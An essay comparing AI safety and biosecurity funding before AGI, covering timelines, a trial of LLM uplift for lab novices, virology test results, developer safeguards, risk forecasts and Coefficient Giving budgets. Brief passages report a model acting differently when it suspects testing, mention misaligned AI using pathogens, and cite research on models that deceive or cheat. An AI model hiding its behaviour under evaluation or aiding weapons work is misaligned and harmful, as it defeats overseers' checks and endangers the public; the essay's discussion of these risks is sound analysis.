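# Should AI safety funders and researchers shift effort to biosecurity before AGI?

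## What the question is and what an answer depends on

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI systems. Much of it is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand harmful releases of biological agents. The two fields draw on different sciences, but some private funders pay for both, and some people could work in either.

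People already use AI in biology, which may raise the chance of a biological catastrophe, whether deliberate or accidental. That added chance is called AI-enabled biorisk. Its size depends largely on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they had before. Dangerous uplift could arrive some years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work (sources differ on the exact threshold). If it does, people who fund or work on AI safety to prevent a catastrophe might do more good, for a while, by turning to biosecurity measures such as respirators.

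### Why one community works on both

The overlap comes mostly from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and working time do the most good. They call this cause prioritisation, which the EA Forum's *Cause Prioritization* describes as finding the most important causes and comparing interventions across areas. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of the same thinking. Alexander Berger's 2014 *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* explained the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, by which he meant risks bad enough to change the very long-term future.

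Open Philanthropy's *Possible global catastrophic risks* puts biological weapons, AI and nuclear weapons in a single entry, on the grounds that more powerful technology may make wars, terrorist acts and accidents more dangerous. It lists natural pandemics separately because the writer expected technology mostly to reduce that risk. In an early update, Open Philanthropy named hiring someone full-time for biosecurity as its highest priority among these risks and put AI in the second rank, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. That order has since reversed, and the funder's AI safety budget is now several times its biosecurity budget.

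In a 2017 talk, Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave the early reasons for funding biosecurity. She was concerned only with events that would kill or severely impair a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza did, with deaths in the hundreds of millions or the billions. This excluded Ebola and Zika. Specialists call such events global catastrophic biological risks. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines them similarly, as events that could severely damage civilisation and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The difference affects the comparison with AI. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity might well recover, so a funder who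 counts only existential harm would give it much less weight.

Zabel's best guess was that deliberate attacks pose the largest risk and natural outbreaks the smallest, with laboratory accidents in between. She ranked natural outbreaks lowest because no natural disease has ended humanity or, in recent times, brought civilisation near collapse, and because she knew of only one confirmed mammal species that a disease had driven to extinction. (The human evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to report a human extinction, but the animal evidence doesn't have that problem.) She also gave reasons to worry more about natural outbreaks, chiefly that travel now carries diseases everywhere and that interdependent economies may be more fragile than older ones.

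She also conceded that there have been few deliberate attacks in history, so she had to base her ranking on trends rather than past cases. Gene editing was improving, genetic material was getting cheaper to make, skilled laboratories were spreading around the world, and governments were not keeping up. Her ranking is therefore a forecast, and she presented it as preliminary. She did not list AI tools among the causes in 2017, but they would be an obvious addition now.

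Her comparison with AI alignment has held up well. She thought biology posed the smaller danger to the far future and also offered less to gain, because a well-designed AI could do enormous good, whereas the best result in biosecurity is that no catastrophe happens. She saw a few capable laboratories in AI, mostly with good intentions, but feared a future in which millions of people could use biology to do serious damage and a few of them wished to. She also pointed out that defenders in biology can develop countermeasures on their own. A company can make better masks without an attacker's consent, whereas an alignment researcher who finds a safer training method still needs AI developers to adopt it.

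As a result, the two fields do different daily work. AI safety includes research on why models deceive or cheat, methods for controlling a model whose goals may be wrong, measuring what models can do, securing them against theft, and policy. Biosecurity includes rules for risky research, checks on who buys synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and medicines. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's 2026 invitation to applicants, lists clean air and protective equipment alongside technical safeguards and governance. Biodefence is the part of biosecurity that protects people once a dangerous agent exists. Some biodefence is pathogen-agnostic, meaning it works without anyone knowing in advance which organism is spreading. A good respirator is pathogen-agnostic, but a vaccine usually isn't, because it has to match its target.

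When Zabel spoke, biosecurity had long lacked money and people were leaving the field. A year later, in *Open Philanthropy Project update on biosecurity*, she told a similar audience that there were still few effective altruists in biosecurity, though she hoped their number was growing.

### The years before AGI

The pre-AGI interval is the period between now and AGI, when people with limited AI help remain the main source of biological risk. Each year carries some chance of a biological catastrophe, so the total chance grows with the length of the interval. If the annual chance is *p* and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, which for small *p* is close to *p* × *T*. With an invented annual chance of 0.1%, the total is about 0.6% over six years and about 2.4% over twenty-four.

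Some forecasters support each of those three spans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was September 2032, according to a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median forecast from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is 2050.

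Part of this gap comes from how AGI is defined. The panel's definition is demanding. Lee notes that it requires AI to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The wording of a question alone can also move an answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their answer for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098.

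Forecasters' track records don't settle when AGI will arrive either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the last eighteen months and found superforecasters far too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow, which is a reason to think 2050 is too late. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the fast forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter pieces of real research than those forecasts imply. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case AGI comes later. A funder of both fields could reasonably adopt that test.

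AGI's effect on biological risk is also uncertain. Some argue that aligned AI would supply the defences, which could end the risk. AGI might instead increase the risk by giving more people expert help, or because a misaligned system could use pathogens as a weapon. Or AI might determine humanity's fate in some other way, making the pandemic question irrelevant.

These possibilities affect the value of any defence that takes time to build. Suppose a stockpile of masks takes three years. If AGI is one year away, the masks come too late to protect anyone before it arrives. If AGI is six years away, they provide three years of protection before it, and if it is twenty-four years away, they provide twenty-one. Their value after AGI depends on which of the outcomes above occurs. If AGI worsens biological risk, they may be worth more after it than before.

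A short interval before AGI favours work that produces results quickly, whether in AI safety or biosecurity. It does not favour AI safety as a whole, because safety research that matures in 2030 will not help with a system that a company builds in 2027.

The annual chance need not stay constant, either. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 post, argues that the world is in or close to a transitional period in which biodefence work has unusual leverage, partly because AI may be increasing the threat. If the annual chance doubled every year, about half of the interval's risk would fall in its final year, and even a short interval could be dangerous. The post was written to recruit fellows, which is a reason to stress urgency, so its claim needs independent evidence of how much uplift AI gives.

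### What the next dollar does

Besides the length of the interval, the answer depends on how large each risk is, how much effort each already receives, and how much difference additional effort would make.

Most estimates put the risk from AI well above the risk from biology. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, Portfolio reports. The answers date from December 2024, and only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) acknowledges that the probability of extinction from bioweapons may be extremely low, but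 estimates that reducing it would cost between ten cents and some tens of dollars per year of life saved. That estimate counts the lives of future people, and the cost would be much higher without them.

So AI is probably the larger risk, but where the next dollar should go depends on marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar or worker rather than the average one. Marginal value can be high in a less important field if that field has received little so far. For example, food matters more to a family than a smoke alarm does, but a family with a full fridge and no alarm should spend its next twenty dollars on an alarm. Once it has one or two alarms, it should go back to buying food.

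Suppose that spending *S* on a risk of size *R* does good in proportion to *R* × *k* × ln *S*, where *k* is tractability, or how much of a problem a given increase in effort would remove. Each doubling of the budget then does the same additional good, and the next dollar does good in proportion to *R* × *k* / *S*. The ratio *R* / *S* measures neglectedness, or how little money and labour a problem already receives relative to its size. If AI risk is ten times as large as biological risk, AI safety has twenty times the money, and the two are equally tractable, the next dollar does twice as much good in biosecurity. If AI safety has only five times the money, the next dollar does twice as much good in AI safety. If AI safety has twenty times the money but biosecurity is half as tractable, the next dollar does equal good in either field.

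All of these numbers are invented, and the logarithm is only a convenient assumption. It probably fails when a field is so small that it has nobody to spend the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient Giving, says that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also names staff time as the main limit on what its grantmaking can achieve. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that people in biosecurity say they have a clear plan and available funding but lack entrepreneurial people to carry out large projects. If these accounts are right, people are scarcer than money in both fields, and a funder who moves money from one to the other without finding people to use it changes very little.

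Money and talent therefore need separate answers. People, unlike dollars, are not interchangeable. Each person has a comparative advantage, the field in which their output is highest relative to what others would produce there. For a machine-learning researcher with a rare skill in alignment, that field is probably AI safety. The case is less clear for a generalist, whose main skills are in operations, management, writing or analysis rather than a technical specialty. When an audience member asked Zabel in 2017 how readily someone trained in machine learning could contribute to biosecurity, she said she had never seen anyone try. She guessed that the background would be neither a strong drawback nor a huge benefit, and suggested a further degree or a job at an established organisation, which is a slow route if AGI is close.

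### Moving resources or directing new ones

A funder can shift existing resources to biosecurity by ending AI safety grants and spending the money on biosecurity instead, or by persuading people to leave AI safety jobs for biosecurity ones. Besides reducing AI safety work, this causes disruption, because projects stop halfway, organisations lose staff they have trained, and the people who move spend months learning a new field. The shift is worthwhile only if the gain in biosecurity exceeds the combined losses from reduced AI safety work and disruption.

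Directing only new resources to biosecurity requires less evidence than moving existing ones. No project has to stop, so the comparison is between the next dollar in one field and the next dollar in the other. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* makes this more modest kind of claim when it argues that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people should choose biosecurity over AI. It does not extend that claim to people already working on AI safety. The distinction may soon matter a good deal for funding, because Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, of uncertain size and timing. If it comes, biosecurity's share could rise without anyone cutting an AI safety grant.

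The remaining option is to keep the current split between AI safety and biosecurity. That is reasonable if the next dollar does about as much good in either field, or if nobody can tell which is better and switching is sure to have drawbacks. But when budgets are growing, keeping the split also means deciding to send most of the new money to AI safety.

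## How much AI raises biological risk: a laboratory trial, model tests and expert forecasts

Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A shortage of trained people can't fully explain why attacks are so rare, because American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and almost none of those graduates has used their training to try to hurt anyone.

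AI raises the risk only if it supplies something would-be attackers lack. A good chatbot could be dangerous if they lack knowledge, but it changes much less if they lack money, patience or a working laboratory. Batalis says that with so few cases it is hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments and forecasts.

### A trial with 153 novices

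The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could search the internet but not use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

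Both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs, but nobody taught them the laboratory work, and they had to do it alone. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

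The LLMs made no detectable difference to how many people finished the three core tasks, the measure Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Some other measures were more favourable to the LLM group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of which were reached by a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have modestly reduced the chance of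 success or more than doubled it.

### How much a null result rules out

The trial was too small. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. Only about 6% of each group did, so one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. Low completion rates are expected when people must succeed at several hard tasks in a row. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three.

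Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. It is now hard to believe that a 2025 chatbot made a novice ten times as likely to succeed, which was a reasonable view before the trial.

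The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. These omissions could bias the result in either direction, because a real attacker would face extra obstacles but an LLM might help with some of them.

The models in the trial are also old. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, one of its senior authors notes in reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. By November 2026 even the newest model tested was more than a year old.

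Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the older ones didn't. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. In that case, a more capable chatbot might not help much. Or the older models may have given bad advice, which newer models could correct.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND Corporation, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found a good deal of bad advice. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials, a step that needs a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the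 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose choices could have worked. On their count, 41% of those who chose correctly went on to succeed, compared with 21% on the original count.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial, but not proof, because some of the people who chose wrongly would have failed in the lab anyway, and most of the 29 who chose well failed too. On this evidence, wrong advice and lack of practice both held novices back, and better models mainly remove the wrong advice.

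Repeating the trial would settle more than further argument could, and it would be cheap by the standards of AI safety or biosecurity. METR's author says the first trial cost $1.9 million and recommends running a new one about every six months. He thinks the main constraint is people, especially people who are very good at operations, since the first trial took a team of four more than a year. For a funder unsure how much to move to biosecurity, a repeat may be one of the better things to fund, if someone can be found to run it.

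### Why models do so much better on tests

On written tests the models look far more capable. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and several partners built from questions about failed laboratory experiments that are meant to be hard to answer from a web search. In the first results, reported in 2025 by TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In August 2026, when announcing a grant for its pathogen detection work, SecureBio said that frontier models now outscore every expert it has tested in that expert's own field.

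SecureBio raises money for pandemic defences, so it has some financial interest in alarming scores, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A bigger problem is how to interpret the scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model, treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. It also leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they need images, so scores from different reports may not be comparable.

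Weaker models can't explain the poor laboratory results, because models of much the same generation as those in the laboratory trial helped novices solve biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

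Similar models thus had a large effect on how accurately people answered questions, but little or no effect on whether they completed laboratory tasks. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the studies used different measures and Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants. Still, the difference is big enough that laboratory work itself probably accounts for much of it.

One reason is that an expert writes the exam question, so it already contains the right vocabulary and the details that matter, and the model only has to reason from them. A novice whose cell culture is dying doesn't know which details matter and may not recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

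Many people also use LLMs badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to the model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a delicate procedure helps more than reading a description of it.

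A laboratory procedure can fail because of a single wrong decision, whereas an exam still gives marks for the other answers. If a procedure requires ten correct decisions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 90%. A modest improvement on an exam could therefore mean a large and quite sudden improvement in the laboratory. These numbers are invented, and real decisions aren't independent, but the example is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result will hold for the models of 2027.

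All of this evidence concerns novices. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist, who would know what to ask and could spot a bad answer. METR's author expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. At least one report of real use fits the worry about experts better than the worry about novices. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is the company's own account, and "could support" covers a wide range of conduct.

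### What the developers decided

AI developers have to decide what to release before better trials are available. The large ones have set thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Until recently, they could argue that their models were below the biological thresholds because the models did worse than experts on tests. METR's author points out that this argument no longer works, because the models now do better than experts.

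OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because, Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the stricter tier at the time, but said it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real uplift.

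These decisions are weaker evidence of danger than they look, because "We can't rule it out" describes the company's uncertainty. A careful company would say it well before any model was dangerous, so funders can't conclude from a crossed threshold that attacks have become more likely.

Anthropic also has a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. It revised the threshold's wording in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross the threshold. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes evidence from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Teams of scientists used the model on demanding research problems, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders also estimated that repeating the work without the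 model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic described persistent failures of judgement by the model, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Zvi agrees with the decision but complains, fairly, that Anthropic does not say what result would have triggered the threshold. The model nearly doubled the amount of expert labour it replaced, and a reader of the card can't tell whether another doubling would trigger it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid crossing the threshold, since stronger safeguards annoy paying customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in tests a poorer guide to its behaviour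 elsewhere.

Safeguards can also fail when part of a company's traffic bypasses them without the company realizing it. The broadly available version of the November model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and scientists can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The report does not show that any contractor did harm.

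### What forecasters expect

The chance of an actual outbreak can only be forecast, because neither trials nor thresholds measure it. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

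Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimates meant that the annual risk was already five times the baseline.

It probably wasn't, judging by the institute's next study. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after August 2025, when o3's result was public. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of forecasters were different, but it suggests that people react less to a test score than they say they will.

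Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 forecasters to predict the laboratory trial before its results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish the core tasks, more than double the success rate. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%, but they also expected LLMs to double the success rate, which did not happen in the trial.

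Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter at 1% or more. Those two groups differed by a factor of at least 200, and a calculation that uses only the median leaves out that disagreement.

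The forecasters did think that laboratory uplift would matter. If a future trial found that 25% of an LLM group finished against 5% of an internet group, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants finished, it would be 1.3%. But their median forecast was that only 7% of the LLM group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look too low given what Rodriguez and colleagues later found about the errors of 2025 models, and forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tests.

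These differences add up over the years before AGI. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 1.2% over six years and 4.7% over twenty-four. At 1.5% a year, those chances rise to about 9% and 30%. The higher rate would make such an epidemic one of the likelier disasters of the coming decades, while at the lower rate it would be a serious risk that AI has so far done little to change.

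In the 2025 study, experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. These estimates are guesses about a hypothetical world and assume the safeguards work as intended. In early 2026, according to Transformer, American law still did not require anyone to do such screening.

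If the experts are roughly right, measures that people already understand can prevent most of the added risk, which favours biosecurity spending. It also limits how much money would be useful, because passing a legal requirement takes political work more than large grants. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

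### Millions of deaths or extinction

The catastrophes that first drew effective altruists to biosecurity would be thousands of times larger than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and the forecasts above provide almost no information about them. The best-known figures for such catastrophes come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts debate their estimates in 2022.

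Ord, a philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 and, separately, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The expert figures below come from specialists in each risk.

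| Estimate | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Tournament experts, a tenth of humanity dies | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Tournament superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, puts the existential risk from biology at 1 to 3%, close to the estimates from Ord and the tournament's experts. Ajeya Cotra also included an estimate for biology alongside one for AI when she called on generalists to change fields in 2025.

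Experts and superforecasters disagree about the size of AI and biological risks, but for catastrophes short of extinction, both groups think AI is about three or four times as dangerous. They disagree about that ratio for extinction. In the logarithmic model above, if the two fields are equally tractable and AI is three times as dangerous, extra money does more good in biosecurity once AI safety has more than three times as much funding. If AI is 38 times as dangerous, as the superforecasters' extinction forecasts imply, AI safety would need more than 38 times as much funding before that was true. A funder who mainly wants to prevent mass death can therefore justify a shift to biosecurity much more easily than one who counts only extinction and trusts the superforecasters.

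Two things weaken the comparison. The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed, and many people have since revised their views of AI. The forecasts cover the period to 2100 or beyond, so only part of the biological risk they describe falls before AGI.

### Thorstad's objection and mirror bacteria

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that very little evidence supports the higher estimates of existential biorisk. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that killing nearly everyone is a different problem from killing millions. A pathogen would have to reach remote islands and isolated communities, and keep spreading while governments closed borders and people stayed at home. No past event comes near this. Advocates of the higher estimates sometimes reply that publishing their best evidence would help attackers. That may be true, but it means others can't check the evidence.

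This is a strong objection to the numerical estimates. Ord's one in thirty is a considered judgement, not the output of a model, and Snyder-Beattie himself accepted in a 2017 paper on cost-effectiveness that the probability might be extremely low. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.01%, a hundredth of the biology experts' figure. People who choose to study a danger are likely to have already thought it was large, so the experts' higher figure isn't clearly the better one.

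Snyder-Beattie replies that mirror bacteria are a concrete example of how biology could threaten everyone. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same hand for the same kind of molecule. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand throughout. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so those of humans, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to recognise it.

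The example answers part of Thorstad's objection. A bacterium that persisted in soil and water and also infected crops and animals would not need to spread from person to person, so distance and quarantine would offer much less protection. The scientists also published their reasoning, so outsiders can examine and dispute it, for instance by asking whether such an organism could find enough food it could digest.

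Mirror bacteria are a reason to put existential biorisk above the superforecasters' 0.01%, but they don't show that it is anywhere near 3%. To get from mirror bacteria to an estimate of 1 to 3%, one has to believe that somebody will learn to make them, that somebody will then do so despite the warnings, and that the result will be as bad as the scientists fear. The second of these is less likely because many of the researchers closest to the work have called for it to stop.

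They also have little to do with novices using chatbots. Making a mirror bacterium would take highly skilled scientists years, so AI would raise the danger mainly by speeding up their research. A trial that tests whether beginners can finish a set of laboratory tasks can't measure that effect, so a funder concerned mainly with extinction should give its result little weight.

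## Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets, 2024 to 2026

The same person leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking for AI safety and for biosecurity, so it should find comparing the two fields easier than most funders do. Its 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Ratio |
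|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (forecast for the full year) | over $150 million (so far) | not yet known |

The 2026 figures can't be compared exactly because the AI figure is a twelve-month forecast, while the biosecurity figure stops at the date of the post. Dividing one by the other gives 6.7 to 1, which is too high unless the biosecurity team made no more grants that year. The post includes a total for August, so at most about a third of the year remained. If biosecurity grants had continued at the same pace, they would have reached about $225 million, for a ratio of 4.4 to 1. That estimate is rough because both figures are minimums and grants don't arrive at an even pace. In August alone, the funder committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

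### What the totals include

The AI total covers technical research, security (such as protecting models from theft) and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). The post does not mention AI governance grants as part of this total, although Coefficient Giving makes many. If the total excludes them, the gap between the two fields is wider than the table shows. The total may include them, though, because *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated in May 2026 that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, would give about $1 billion in AI grants that year, apparently including governance.

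Technical research is less than half of the AI total. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that funding for this research grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Counting only technical research, AI received 2.4 times as much as biosecurity in 2025. This comparison isn't fair either, because the biosecurity total presumably includes policy work and fieldbuilding.

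The two budgets also overlap in subject. Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do, and that governments and AI companies already use some of these tests to measure whether AI can help create a pandemic. The biosecurity team pays for evaluations of AI models in biology and for software that detects misuse. Moving one of these projects to the other team would change the ratio between the budgets even if the work stayed the same.

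These figures are all commitments, which can cover several years of spending. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research organisation Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years. So even if the forecast is right, the AI safety field will not spend $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026.

### Five times the money without a cut

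Biosecurity's budget grew fivefold between 2024 and the 2026 post, without any cut to the AI safety budget. If the forecast holds, the AI budget will have grown about sixfold over the same period. Between 2024 and 2025, the last two complete years, biosecurity gained $35 million and AI safety gained $183 million. The money that went to biosecurity could in principle have gone to AI instead, so the growth had an opportunity cost, but it didn't force any AI safety project to stop.

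Both budgets also grew faster than the funder expected. The biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million over the year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May. The team had passed $150 million well before December. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because his teams might spend their time creating new organisations instead, but AI giving is now on course to nearly triple. These underestimates are some evidence that both fields can absorb more money than the people closest to them predict.

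Biosecurity funding started from a very low base. A page of older grants on Open Philanthropy's website lists 24 biosecurity grants, mostly from 2023 to 2025, totalling about $32 million. Half were for less than $420,000, and the largest was $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a single AI grant of $160 million, about five times that total, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

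### How the funder justifies the split

Coefficient Giving argues for its AI budget at much greater length than for its biosecurity budget. The head of both programmes thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing fast progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and the revenue growth of AI companies. The programme head also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

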